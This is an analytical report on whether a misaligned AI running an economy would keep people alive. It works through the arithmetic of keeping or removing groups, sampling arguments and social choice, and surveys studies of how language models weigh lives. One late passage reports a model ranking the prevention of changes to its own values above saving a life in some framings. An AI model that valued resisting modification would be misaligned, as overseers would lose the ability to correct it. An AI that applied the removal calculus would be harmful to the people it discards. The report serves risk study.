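# The differing value of people and the cost of keeping them in an AI-run economy

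## The question and the ideas it rests on

In an AI-run economy, AI systems make most decisions about production, investment and the use of resources. Economics and the study of AI risk both bear on whether such systems, if they pursued goals of their own, would have reason to keep people alive and, if so, which people.

Suppose an AI controls a river valley, including its farmland, the dam that supplies its electricity, and a battery factory. Forty thousand people live there. The AI is misaligned, meaning its goals conflict with what its makers intended, and no government is strong enough to overrule it. Some residents repair the turbines or grow food. Others are children, or retired, or ill. All of them use land, water and power that could go to the factory instead. The AI has to choose how to treat them, and leaving them alone is one of the choices.

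What the AI does depends on what the residents are worth to it. "Worth" and "value" here mean a person's usefulness to an AI, or their weight in its decisions. A person's moral worth is a separate matter, and no such calculation bears on it.

This report relies mainly on a few terms from economics and decision theory. An optimiser is an agent that picks whichever available action best serves its goal, like a chess program that scores thousands of possible moves and plays the best one. Autonomous AI is AI that can do whole jobs and make decisions without a person involved. An example is an AI that runs a warehouse, orders the stock and pays the suppliers without a manager's approval. The term does not cover a program that drafts letters for a clerk to check.

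Instrumental value is what something is worth as a means to a further goal. A mechanic has instrumental value to the valley's AI if the turbines would stop without repairs. Terminal value is what something is worth to an agent for its own sake. The residents would have terminal value if their survival were even a small part of the AI's goal. The distinction matters for safety because a mechanic loses instrumental value once a robot can do the repairs more cheaply, but keeps any terminal value, which people who never repaired anything can also have.

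Marginal product is the extra output from adding one more worker. If ten mechanics keep the turbines running 95% of the time and an eleventh raises that to 96%, the eleventh's marginal product is the electricity generated in that additional 1% of the time, however skilled the mechanic is. Opportunity cost is the value of the best alternative to the option chosen. If the best other use of a wheat field is a solar farm, the opportunity cost of growing wheat there is the electricity the panels would have supplied.

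### The keep-or-remove comparison

These ideas combine into a rough test. An optimiser in the AI's position keeps a person if

value of the person's work + weight on the person's survival + cost of removal > upkeep cost.

Upkeep cost means the resources needed to keep the person alive, including what those resources would have produced in their best alternative use. The cost of removal includes the effort of driving people out or killing them, the damage they do if they resist, and the chance that the attempt fails and they switch the AI off. The weight on survival is terminal value, measured like everything else in units of output, as the amount the AI would give up to have this person alive.

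Removing a person has a one-time cost, while their work and upkeep recur every year, so all three have to be counted over the same period. Suppose a mechanic's work adds 30 units of output a year and upkeep costs 20. The AI gains 10 units a year and has no reason to remove the mechanic. If repair robots then reduce the mechanic's marginal product to 5, keeping the mechanic loses the AI 15 units a year. If removal costs 60 units, the AI does better to keep the mechanic over any period shorter than four years (60 divided by 15) and to remove the mechanic over any longer one. For an AI that valued later gains less than present ones, the period would have to be longer before removal was worthwhile, and perhaps no period would be long enough.

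If the AI places a weight of 15 units a year on the mechanic's survival, the yearly loss disappears and the AI never gains from removing the mechanic, however long its horizon. So an obstacle that makes removal expensive may only delay a patient optimiser, whereas a modest but lasting concern for people can protect them indefinitely, provided it is at least as large as the yearly shortfall. A weight of 5 would leave a shortfall of 10 and only move the break-even point from four years to six.

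The test is crude. It considers each person separately, though a mechanic needs a doctor and a farmer, and may stop work if the AI harms the mechanic's children. It also assumes that a single AI makes the choice and knows the figures. But it does show that anyone who expects people to survive, or to die, must be making a claim about the size of one of these four terms.

The AI could treat people in four ways. It might employ them, paying them because their work is worth more to it than the pay. It might support them, supplying food and power without requiring work in return, either because it values their survival or because feeding them takes fewer resources than fighting them. It might ignore them, leaving them to live on whatever land and tools they hold. Or it might remove them, by expelling or killing them. It could do all four in one valley at the same time, for example by employing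 the mechanics, supporting the mechanics' families, ignoring the shepherds on the high ground and removing the residents of a village that sits on a lithium deposit.

Ignoring people may be the least stable of these, though it sounds the mildest after support. It lasts only while the AI has no better use for what people hold. An AI that ignores people can also harm them, since a factory that poisons a river kills the people downstream even if they play no part in the AI's plans.

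Employment is the treatment that economists have most to say about. A person whose marginal product is very small may be unable to earn the subsistence wage, the lowest pay on which a person can stay alive, but that alone does not kill anyone. Children and most retired people already live without wages, on property (savings, a house, a pension fund), transfers such as state benefits, or their families' income. If the AI respected the residents' title to the dam and paid them rent, they could all live comfortably even if none of them were useful as workers. A low wage is dangerous because it makes people depend entirely on these other sources, and each source depends on someone's willingness to honour a claim, such as a court that enforces the title, a government that can still collect taxes, or a relative who still has an income.

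### From "they will need us" to economic displacement

In 2012 the researcher Kaj Sotala was sorting replies to warnings about advanced AI into categories. He asked readers of an online forum for examples of one category, "They Will Need Us", which covered claims that AI poses no great danger because it will always need something that people have.

One reader argued that a very capable AI would preserve people as objects of study, even if it had no sympathy for them and cared only about accumulating gold atoms. It would want to know what sort of aliens it might one day meet, and its own origins would be among the best evidence. The reader did not extend this to every possible AI. Others replied that such research would soon yield less and less, that a single generation of people might supply all the data needed, and that the AI could study other AIs using fewer resources. The strongest reply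 granted that people might be an inexhaustible subject, but said that keeping them would still have to be a better use of resources, at the margin, than anything else the AI could think of. Many arguments that AI will need people fail this opportunity cost test because they show only that people are useful.

Eight years later, in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) listed economic displacement among the social conditions that could make human extinction more likely. In their scenario, companies run entirely by AI spread from finance and manufacturing into mining and forestry, until some combination of them can sustain and expand an economy without people. People then have nothing left to bargain with. Critch and Krueger credit Alan Turing with an early version of the argument, in his 1951 text "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory".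 They describe the scenario as something to guard against and do not forecast that it will happen.

The 2012 discussion imagined one powerful AI deciding whether people were worth the trouble. The 2020 scenario usefully changes the question, because it may involve no such decision. Thousands of companies each buy the cheapest inputs, and people lose their place in the economy without any company having weighed their survival. Critch and Krueger also separate two stages that are easily confused. In their view, an economy in which machines do most of the trading and consuming is bleak, but it threatens human survival only once it could carry on without people.

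### How far an AI-run economy has come by December 2026

The best-known measure of AI autonomy is the "time horizon", which researchers at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, introduced in a paper in March 2025. They timed skilled people on a set of tasks, gave the same tasks to AI models, and worked out the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. Length here means the time a person needs, so a model with a two-hour horizon has even odds on a job that takes an expert two hours, however fast the model works. At the time, the leading models had a horizon of about 50 minutes. In May 2026 METR added a notice to its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it was using. In November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added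 tasks that would take people far longer and tasks that were more open-ended. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the original plot had shown the horizon doubling every four months, and that the update showed some abilities still growing exponentially.

This growth has been measured mostly on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which come with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. METR says even an eight-hour horizon would not let AI automate all jobs, because the people it times are more like new hires than like staff who know the project, horizons vary greatly between fields, and most jobs involve dealing with other people and have no automatic test of success. Judgement also remains a weak point. METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its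 staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America.

Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) argues that the gap between such benchmarks and ordinary work is enormous. Naam used the stricter standard of 80% success and compared an extrapolation of METR's trend with figures that OpenAI and Google have released about AI use inside their own companies. For September 2026 the extrapolation gave 26.7 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's own estimate and 177 times Google's, implying real horizons of roughly 12 and 9 minutes. When Naam compared the same models on both sides, the ratios fell to 33 and 41. The exact multiples deserve caution, because the benchmark side is reconstructed from a more general index of AI ability and Naam had little data from Anthropic, another leading developer. The direction of the gap is credible, since METR itself has found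 that AI does worse on messier tasks. An AI that can finish a day's programming unaided half the time is therefore still some way from being able to run the valley.

The other indicator is the share of national income that goes to workers. Crosby's *A new low for American workers* (2026), citing Bureau of Labor Statistics figures, reports that the US share fell from 63.9% in early 2000 to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. A separate measure, employees' pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income, was 49.6% in the third quarter. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that 2026 is on course to be the first year below half on that measure since records began in 1929. The two series use different methods, so the difference between 52.8% and 49.6% is not a fall in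 a single quarter.

AI cannot explain all of the fall in labour's share of US national income. EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026) covered a speech in which Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, pointed out that the share held between 60% and 65% for decades after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001. Chatbots came into wide use two decades later. Barr also said that there had been "relatively little displacement" of workers by AI so far, and cited evidence of AI adding jobs. Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026) reports that he also warned that AI may already be replacing labour in some sectors, especially younger and less experienced workers.

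A falling labour share is a poor measure of how far AI systems are running the economy. The income workers lose goes to company owners, who are people or funds that hold shares for people. The labour share could fall much further while human shareholders and managers still decide what to build and whom to pay. For now, most production depends on human work, and the value of that work would be the largest reason for an optimiser to keep people, if one were in charge.

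## Why the value of humanity is not one number

The value of human work varies enormously from one person to the next, and what each person adds depends on how many others can do the same job. Calling humanity as a whole useful or useless ignores these differences. An optimiser able to treat people differently would have no reason to make either judgment, and would instead work out how many people to keep and which ones.

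Economists distinguish total, average and marginal value. Total value is what an agent would lose if all of something disappeared. Average value is that total divided by the number of units. Marginal value is what one more unit adds, given the units already there. A worker's marginal product is an example. An agent deciding how much of something to keep should look at marginal value, since it measures how much each unit kept or given up would change the total.

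Conservationists ran into the difference between total and marginal value when they tried to show that rainforests pay for themselves as a source of new drugs. *The Price of Biodiversity*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology, accepts that the total value of the world's living things is infinite, because people would give up all they have to preserve the planet's life-support system. But when a landowner clears one more hectare, so many similar hectares remain that the lost one is worth little to a drug company. Similarly, an AI that could not run without people would give up almost anything to avoid losing all of them, but might still gain from losing a billion.

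### A worked example

Suppose an AI runs the whole world's economy, and each person's upkeep takes 10 units of output a year. The figures below are imaginary. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the AI places no weight on anyone's survival and can remove people at no cost.

| Group | Number of people | Yearly output per person | Output minus upkeep, per person | Output minus upkeep, whole group |
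|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 1 million | 500 | +490 | +490 million |
| Technicians | 100 million | 15 | +5 | +500 million |
| Everyone else | 7.9 billion | 1 | −9 | −71.1 billion |

Taken as a whole, humanity produces 9.9 billion units a year and uses 80 billion. The average person produces about 1.2 units and uses 10, so an AI that had to keep everyone or no one would keep no one. An AI that judged each group separately would keep the 101 million specialists and technicians and gain 990 million units a year.

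If each specialist yields 100,000 units instead of 500, humanity as a whole yields 109.4 billion units, well above its upkeep, so an AI that had to keep everyone or no one would keep everyone. An AI that could choose by group would still remove the other 7.9 billion people, who yield 1 unit each and need 10 in upkeep, because removing them would raise its yearly gain from 29 billion units to 100 billion. The enormous total value of human work, as shown by the size of the world's wage bill, is therefore weak evidence that most people would be safe.

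Averages can mislead within a group too. In the original example, the specialists might yield an average of 500 units each because the first 100,000 add 4,955 each and the remaining 900,000, with little left to do, add only 5 each. The AI would then keep 100,000 specialists and remove the rest. If they were all equally skilled, it would hardly matter to the AI which ones it kept.

Nobody has properly counted the people that today's AI systems depend on. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debated when AI could do without people altogether. Cotra guessed that it now takes tens of millions of people to sustain AI systems, and Lee agreed. That is around 1% of the world's population or less. Cotra would like someone to map the whole chain of AI production and track how many people could die without affecting the AI systems.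 Her guess covers only the people needed to keep AI running and growing, so it leaves out people who produce anything else an AI might want.

### Differences other than skill

The example sorts people by what their work yields. People also differ in how much they cost to keep, what they own, and how much they could help or harm the AI, and any of these differences can overturn a ranking by skill.

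- Upkeep varies with where people live. A shepherd on high ground that the AI has no use for might cost half a unit a year. If the shepherd's work is worth 1 unit, the AI gains by keeping the shepherd, while a technician whose town sits on a lithium deposit may cost far more than the 15 units that a technician yields.
- An owner who does no work may be safer than a skilled tenant, but only while someone enforces the owner's title. Without enforcement, owning something valuable is dangerous, because the AI can get hold of it by pushing the owner aside.
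- An engineer who can shut down a data centre is risky to attack and risky to leave alone. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that the engineer does 50,000 units of damage, keeping the engineer costs the AI an extra 50 units a year on average, which is ten times what it gains from a technician.
- Some people could help the AI in ways that do not show up in ordinary output. Those who know how to restart a power station by hand might contribute nothing for decades and then rescue the AI after a solar storm.

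An AI that cared about people for their own sake might also care about some more than others, which would alter the ranking again.

### Why people cannot be picked one at a time

The calculations so far leave out people's need for one another. Suppose each worker in the original example needs one other person, who yields 1 unit and costs 10. A technician's surplus of 5 does not cover that person's net cost of 9, so each pair loses the AI 4 units a year and technicians are no longer worth keeping. A specialist's surplus of 490 covers up to 54 dependants (54 × 9 = 486). The number of survivors, including the specialists, would be 2 million if each specialist had one dependant and 55 million if each had 54.

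The result depends heavily on the ratio. If two technicians could share a dependant, such as a cook, the AI would gain 1 unit a year from the three of them. All 100 million technicians would be worth keeping again, along with 50 million cooks.

A stable workforce has about one child or retired person for every worker, because people who live for 80 years and work for 40 spend half their lives out of work. An AI that expected robots to replace its technicians within 20 years could avoid part of the cost of supporting these dependants by keeping its present technicians and preventing them from having children. A. Nobody, a pseudonymous essayist who thinks that people might survive as emergency caretakers of an AI's machinery, sees reproduction as the weak point of such a scheme. Governments that restricted childbearing have often provoked unrest, and drugs or conditioning strong enough to suppress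 the wish for children might also damage the ability to improvise, which is the reason for keeping caretakers.

Supply chains make it even harder to select people individually. Lee gave the example of a mine in Chile where robots might do 99% of a job, but someone has to be on site to do the remaining 1%. Such jobs are all over the world, so an AI could not gather the necessary workers in one town, and workers at each outpost would need their own food and medical care. Cotra raised the possibility that a thousand unskilled people, wearing cameras and earpieces so that an AI could direct them, might be enough to sustain an AI population. Lee thought it would take tens of millions. If an AI supplied all the knowledge and needed people only for manual work, it would rank them very differently from the table, and a healthy labourer in the right place could be worth more to it than a distinguished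 scientist.

A population can also be too small. Conservation biologists use the term "minimum viable population" for the smallest population with a good chance of surviving for a chosen period. A few thousand people might be enough to avoid dangerous inbreeding, but they could not run medical schools or make their own insulin. An AI that wanted people capable of advanced work would have to keep a much larger society, or supply such things itself and include them in the cost of upkeep.

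People can also choose to depend on one another. Suppose the specialists refuse to work unless the AI also keeps the technicians, along with one dependant for every worker. Agreeing would cost the AI 9 million units a year for the specialists' dependants and 400 million for the technicians and theirs. Since the specialists bring in a surplus of 490 million, the AI would still be 81 million units better off than if it lost them. The strike would save 202 million people, compared with 2 million under separate bargaining. In the version where each specialist yields 100,000 units, the specialists could demand that the AI keep everyone alive, and it would gain 29 billion units a year by agreeing. An AI that can deal with groups separately would therefore be wrong to value humanity as a block, unless people manage to bind themselves together in this way.

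Such a strike would be hard to hold together. The AI could offer better terms to workers who broke it, threaten their relatives, or wait until it had built replacements. Cotra thinks this is why the number of people an AI needs matters. Once it can manage with thousands or hundreds, a small group of defectors or coerced workers may be enough. Tens of millions of people are much harder to bribe or guard, so a large, scattered workforce protects its members better than a small, brilliant one, even if both are worth the same to the AI.

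### Keeping people as a sample

People might also be worth keeping for what an AI could learn from them, or in case it needed them later. In *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence*, an open letter, Miller, Häggström and colleagues (2023) address a future AI that neither loves nor hates people. They encouraged readers to share the letter so that it would end up in training data. They argue that an AI planning to turn whole planets into computers will come to know far more than it does now, and may then discover a use for people. If it has killed everyone by then, bringing people back could take more resources than keeping them alive would have. They add that people would happily go on generating training data and, given a few centuries, could build machines to search for other ways of being valuable to the AI.

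A critic on the same forum accepted that some of these were reasons to keep people, but denied that they were reasons to keep billions. The critic argued that a few thousand animals would be enough to conserve the three-toed sloth, and that an AI could likewise get most of the benefits Miller and colleagues describe from a few thousand people. It could house them in a space habitat and shut off life support if they rebelled.

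Research on the search for new drugs supports the critic, up to a point. Simpson, Sedjo and Reid (1996), in *Valuing Biodiversity for Use in Pharmaceutical Research*, calculated an upper limit on what one more species is worth to drug companies, and found it modest even on favourable assumptions. Suppose that N other species are available, each species has the same chance p of yielding a product worth R, and each test costs c. One more species is then worth

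(pR − c) × (1 − p)^N.

The first bracket is the expected profit from testing the extra species. The second part is the chance that all the other species have failed, since the company stops searching once one succeeds. The extra species is therefore worth little if p is very low, because the expected profit is small, or if p is high, because an earlier species has almost certainly succeeded. *Search, bioprospecting, and biodiversity conservation* (Costello and Ward, 2007) lists the figures behind the original estimate: a 12 in a million chance of success, a prize of $450 million, a cost of $3,600 per test and 250,000 species. With these figures, the expected profit is $1,800 and the chance of reaching the extra species is about 5%, so it is worth roughly $90 per search. Added up over all future searches and spread over the land the species live on, this comes to about $21 a hectare in western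 Ecuador, the most promising region.

The same reasoning applies to an AI looking for something that only a person can supply, except that the AI must feed everyone while it looks. Suppose each person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of supplying something worth 100,000 units, and upkeep during the search is 10 units per person. The first person is worth 100 units on average. Each further person is worth less, because someone else may already have supplied the same thing, and beyond about 2,300 people the next one is not worth the upkeep. The cut-off is roughly ln(pR/c)/p, where p is each person's chance of supplying the thing, R is its value and c is the upkeep per person. This result is close to the critic's few thousand.

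But the cut-off depends heavily on how rare useful people are. If each person has a one-in-a-billion chance of being useful and the prize is 100 billion units, the first person is again worth 100 units, and the AI would keep about 2.3 billion people. So the comparison with sloths assumes that almost any few thousand people have what the AI might want. Chakrabarti (2025), who revised the open letter, disagrees, arguing that a few people among many billions produce ideas far outside the usual range, and that most of the others sustain the civilisation and the gene pool from which those few emerge. A sample of 5,000 would probably contain no such person and might never produce one.

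That reply works only if an AI could not get the ideas elsewhere. *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, grants for the sake of argument that a superintelligence would benefit from diverse perspectives, but adds that the AI could design minds far more varied than people and cheaper to run. In the formula, such minds would increase N, the number of alternatives, and Costello and Ward found that N matters a great deal. They were trying to explain why their estimate differed from that of the economists Gordon Rausser and Arthur Small, who had valued the same land in Ecuador at $9,177 a hectare. Most of the gap came from the choice of figures. Reducing the pool from 250,000 species to 39,605 alone multiplied the value of each one by 12.5. An AI that could create millions of new minds would enlarge the pool and so reduce each person's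 value as a source of ideas.

An AI that kept only a sample would still have to decide whom to include. Weitzman (1998), in *The Noah's Ark Problem*, derived a rule for choosing which species to protect on a limited budget, which Marginal Revolution's *Marty Weitzman’s Noah’s Ark Problem* (2019) explains in plain terms. The rule is

priority = (D + U) × ΔP ÷ C,

where D is how distinct a species is from its nearest relatives, U is its usefulness apart from that, ΔP is how much a project would raise its chance of survival, and C is what the project costs. Imagine 2,000 speakers of a language that no AI has recorded, with a D of 30 and a U of 2, and a city of 10 million people with a D of 50 and a U of 1,000. If upkeep is 10 units each and protection would raise both groups' chances equally, the speakers have about 150 times the city's priority, although the city is worth over 30 times as much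 in total. An AI collecting knowledge might therefore keep the very people whom an AI hiring workers would pass over.

Weitzman's rule ranks each species separately. *Conservation Priorities when Species Interact* (Courtois, Figuieres and Mulier, 2014) extended it to species that depend on one another. A sample of people would need the same correction, because the 2,000 speakers may rely on a hospital in the city.

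### Waiting, and bringing people back

Miller and colleagues' case for waiting is an instance of what economists call quasi-option value, the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision. The OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* explains that this value arises when the agent is uncertain, the loss is irreversible, and the agent can learn by waiting.

In the worked example, keeping the 7.9 billion people outside the two skilled groups costs the AI 71 billion units a year. If the AI sees a 1% chance that a year of research will reveal a use for them, that use must be worth more than 7.1 trillion units to justify the cost. Keeping just 10,000 of them costs 90,000 units, so at the same odds the use need only be worth more than 9 million. Quasi-option value is therefore a much better argument for keeping a sample than for keeping everyone, as long as the AI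 could rebuild the population from the sample when needed.

Rebuilding a population of 8 billion from 10,000 people would take about 490 years if their number doubled every 25 years. Much of what people know how to do would also have been lost. Lee suggested that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers know things about particular machines that are hard to learn from a book. Cotra answered that companies would by then have trained AI on much of this knowledge, since automating the work is profitable, or that AI might be able to work it out by experiment.

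The critic complained that Miller and colleagues gave no figures to show that recreating people would cost more than keeping them. The complaint is fair, but the critic gave no figures to show the opposite. Which option costs more probably depends on how long the AI can wait. A delay of 490 years may be trivial to an AI with plans for the galaxy, but a population that takes that long to regrow is useless to an AI that needs a large workforce within a decade.

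The AI's reason to wait also protects people less as it learns. One reader of the open letter, replying in the role of an AI with a trivial goal and no concern for people, wrote that it would probably keep them in some form while it was unsure of their use. But the reader added that working out the best strategy would be its top priority, and that its uncertainty would not protect them for long. If so, quasi-option value would be highest early on, when the AI is also most likely to need human work, and people could lose both kinds of protection at about the same time.

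A better reason to keep more than the minimum number of people is that the AI may not know how many it needs. In an essay on when AI could sustain itself if everyone died, Cotra expects a period in which AI does most of the research, robots are common, and it is unclear how replaceable the few remaining human workers are. An AI that removed all but 10 million people and then found that it needed 20 million could cause its own collapse. Supporting extra people would take few resources compared with that loss, so a cautious AI would keep many more than it thought it needed. It would keep fewer extra people as robots took over more of the work and it became able to test whether it still needed anyone.

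A. Nobody makes a related argument that people could serve as a backup, because a solar flare or an electromagnetic pulse could disable machines and leave human minds largely unaffected. The essay still predicts that the AI would keep the population to a minimum, because every additional person uses resources and adds to the risk of sabotage. It also concedes that the AI could probably design a better backup and might regard even a tiny risk of rebellion as unacceptable.

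But keeping a few thousand people alive would not be enough for some of the reasons in the open letter. Miller and colleagues also warn that other AIs might not trust one that had killed its makers and seized their property, and that the AI could be in a simulation built to test how it treats people. Sparing 5,000 people would hardly appease anyone who would punish the AI for killing 8 billion. These reasons would protect large numbers of people, but only if the AI believed someone able to reward or punish it was watching. The critic thought the AI should take the risk.

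Reasons for keeping a sample of people also don't guarantee that its members would live well. Another reader of the letter feared that such arguments might only replace extinction with great suffering, because they gave an AI no reason to provide lives worth living. But A. Nobody expects the caretakers to live in comfort, since contented people would be less likely to rebel and more willing to repair the machines. This reasoning would not help people whom an AI kept only to study, because their contentment might make no difference to the results.

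## Whose values an optimiser serves when people disagree

Suppose now that the AI running the valley is aligned, and its goal is to serve the residents. How useful each resident is to the AI no longer determines how it treats them, but the residents want different things. The farmers want the reservoir's water for their fields, the factory workers want it to generate power for the factory, and the townspeople want the power for their homes. An optimiser needs a single ranking of its options, so an instruction to serve "human values" is incomplete until someone supplies a rule for combining forty thousand people's wishes into one ranking. Different reasonable rules lead to different actions, and the choice of rule can determine who keeps their livelihood. Critch and Krueger distinguish this problem from getting an AI to serve one person, and list separate research directions for it.

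### Adding up welfare

The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for one such rule in 1955. It uses the idea of utility, a number that records how much a person prefers one outcome to another, scaled so that the person ranks gambles by their average utility. Harsanyi assumed that each person ranks gambles this way, that society does too, and that society is indifferent between two options whenever every person is. He proved that society's welfare W must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities (apart from a constant that affects no choice):

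W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ,

where u₁ is the first person's utility, w₁ is the weight on it, and so on.

A two-person example shows why Harsanyi's assumptions lead to a sum of utilities. A coin toss will give Ann 10 units of utility and Ben nothing, or the reverse. A compromise would give them 5 each for certain. Ann and Ben each average 5 either way, so both are indifferent between the two options, and society must be too. Society also values the toss at the average of its two possible results, so the compromise must be worth that same average, with no bonus for leaving both of them with something. Anyone who thinks equality matters in itself has to reject one of the assumptions, as the economist Peter Diamond did in 1967. He pointed out that, if the two unequal results are equally good, the assumptions make society indifferent between tossing the coin and giving Ann the 10 units outright,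 although only the toss gives Ben a chance.

The theorem also does not determine the weights. Utility has no natural unit, so multiplying all of Ann's numbers by ten leaves her preferences unchanged but makes them count ten times as much in the sum, unless her weight is divided by ten. "Equal weights" therefore means nothing until someone chooses a common scale. One proposal sets each person's worst available outcome at 0 and best at 1, but this treats a farmer who might lose the farm and a neighbour who might lose a pleasant view as having the same amount at stake.

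Even with an agreed scale, a total doesn't show who loses. Suppose a policy gives 90 people a gain of 1 each and 10 people a loss of 8 each. The total is 90 − 80 = +10, so an AI that maximises total welfare adopts it. If everyone started level, an AI that protects the worst-off rejects it, because ten people end up 8 units below where they started. A small change in the weights also reverses the result, since the total turns negative once each of the ten counts for more than 1.125 times as much as each winner (90 ÷ 80). A majority vote would pass the policy by 90 to 10, even if the ten lost 800 each.

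The winners could fully compensate the losers by paying about 0.89 each, which would leave each winner 0.11 ahead and nobody worse off. But judged by the sum, the policy is worth adopting whether or not they pay.

With the same figures, a policy that raises average income can leave some people unable to pay for their upkeep. Suppose the units are yearly income, and each of the 100 people receives 15 and needs 10 to stay alive. After the policy, 90 people receive 16 and ten receive 7. Average income has risen from 15 to 15.1, but ten people no longer have enough to live on. If they die and the AI averages over the survivors, the average rises again, to 16, so an AI told to raise average income would have a reason to let the poorest die.

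A sum of utilities avoids that mistake, as long as it counts the full loss from death. If each of the ten loses 100 units of utility by losing their living, the policy scores 90 − 1,000 = −910. But income is much easier to measure than utility, and a loss of 8 looks the same in an income statistic whether it means a cheaper car or starvation. Even measuring utility correctly doesn't always protect the ten, because the sum is higher if they die once more than 1,000 other people gain 1 unit each.

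### Voting in circles

An AI could avoid comparing people's utilities by asking only how they rank the options. Suppose the valley has three groups of equal size, with these preferences about the reservoir:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory workers | Factory | Homes | Farms |
| Townspeople | Homes | Farms | Factory |
| Farmers | Farms | Factory | Homes |

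The workers and farmers prefer the factory to homes, the workers and townspeople prefer homes to farms, and the townspeople and farmers prefer farms to the factory. Whichever option the AI chooses, two-thirds of the residents would prefer a particular alternative. If it puts the options to a vote two at a time and drops the loser each time, the option that enters last always wins. An AI that sets the order of the votes can therefore choose the outcome even if it counts every ballot honestly.

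In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking and also meet three modest conditions. The conditions are that the group prefers X to Y if everyone does, that its ranking of X and Y depends only on how individuals rank those two, and that no single person's preferences always prevail.

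Despite Arrow's theorem, majority voting gives a consistent result when the options lie along a line, such as how much water to release, and each voter prefers amounts closer to their own favourite. The median voter's favourite then beats every alternative. The theorem also applies only to methods that rely on rankings alone. Harsanyi's sum avoids it by using the strength of people's preferences, but someone then has to choose how much weight to give each person's preferences.

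### Exchange rates between lives in language models

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much weight large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, give to lives in different countries. Developers have not set out to train the models to have such weights. In the keep-or-remove comparison, these weights would be the terminal value of each person's survival.

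The researchers described two outcomes, such as saving some number of people from one country or some number from another, and asked which state of the world the model preferred. It could answer only "A" or "B". They repeated each question with the options in both orders and recorded how often the model chose each outcome. They then gave every outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a spread σ(x), choosing the numbers that best fitted the formula

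P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) ÷ √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²) ).

Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns a gap of zero into a probability of 50% and a large gap into one close to 100%. The formula fitted larger models better. The largest models' preferences were circular, like the valley's votes, in fewer than 1% of the sampled sets of three outcomes.

Mazeika and colleagues fitted a utility curve for each country, U(N) = a ln(N) + b, where N is the number of lives, and used the curves to calculate how many lives in one country had the same utility as a given number in another. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Its order, from most to least valued, was Nigeria, Pakistan, India, Brazil, China, Japan, Italy, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. The researchers also give the example of trading two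 lives in Norway for one in Tanzania.

The logarithm makes these ratios very sensitive to small differences in utility. Suppose that saving ten people instead of one raises utility by 1, whatever their country. A fixed utility gap of 0.3 between two countries then gives an exchange rate of 2 to 1, a gap of 1 gives 10 to 1, and a gap of 2 gives 100 to 1. Because a modest shift in a model's answers can greatly change the exchange rate, the order of the countries is better evidence than the rates themselves.

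### How much depends on the question

GPT-4o stopped ranking some countries above others when it was allowed a neutral answer. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) tested the model with the same 11 countries and two answer scales. A four-point scale, which forced the model to lean one way, produced a hierarchy of countries. On a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, GPT-4o chose "No preference" for every pair. Forcing a choice may therefore make a weak preference that only breaks ties look like a strong one. Such a preference could still matter if an AI had one dose of a drug and two patients, but in most real decisions the AI could divide the supply or draw lots.

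The rates also depend on how the question is worded. One critic reran the published code on GPT-4o, adding to each option a statement that the people it did not save would die. The rate fell from 6.2 American lives per Japanese life to 1.7. *Utility Engineering*'s first author replied that the two wordings describe different states of the world, and said that letting models reason before answering brought the rates much closer to one to one. If so, the original figures are closer to snap reactions than considered judgments, and an AI running an economy would presumably reason before deciding who gets medicine.

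Newer models do not all share GPT-4o's ranking. In *LLM Exchange Rates Updated*, the pseudonymous blogger arctotherium (2025) repeated the experiment in October 2025 without letting the models reason. Gemini 2.5 Flash valued Nigerians, its highest group, only 33% above the French, its lowest. GPT-5 valued the groups almost equally, though arctotherium asked it about deaths and asked most other models about curing terminal illness, so the results are not strictly comparable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came closest to GPT-4o. These differences suggest that GPT-4o's ratios were not an unavoidable result of training on human writing.

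Two studies from June 2026 tested more recent models. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, to compare 50 outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task at all. The broad order hardly changed, with saving lives ranked above receiving money and money above debt, but the exchange rates between outcomes varied. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five settings was 2.47 times the lowest, enough to turn a rate of 10 to 1 into about 4 to 1.

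When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's own values or code above preventing one death for six of the seven world regions tested. It did so for two regions when writing a video script, and for none in the other settings. Trhlik and colleagues also found that the bare question, which earlier studies had treated as neutral, was one of the most unusual settings. However, Claude ranked the human-life outcomes in nearly the same order in every setting, with a correlation of 0.96 between the two least similar. For a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, that correlation was 0.42.

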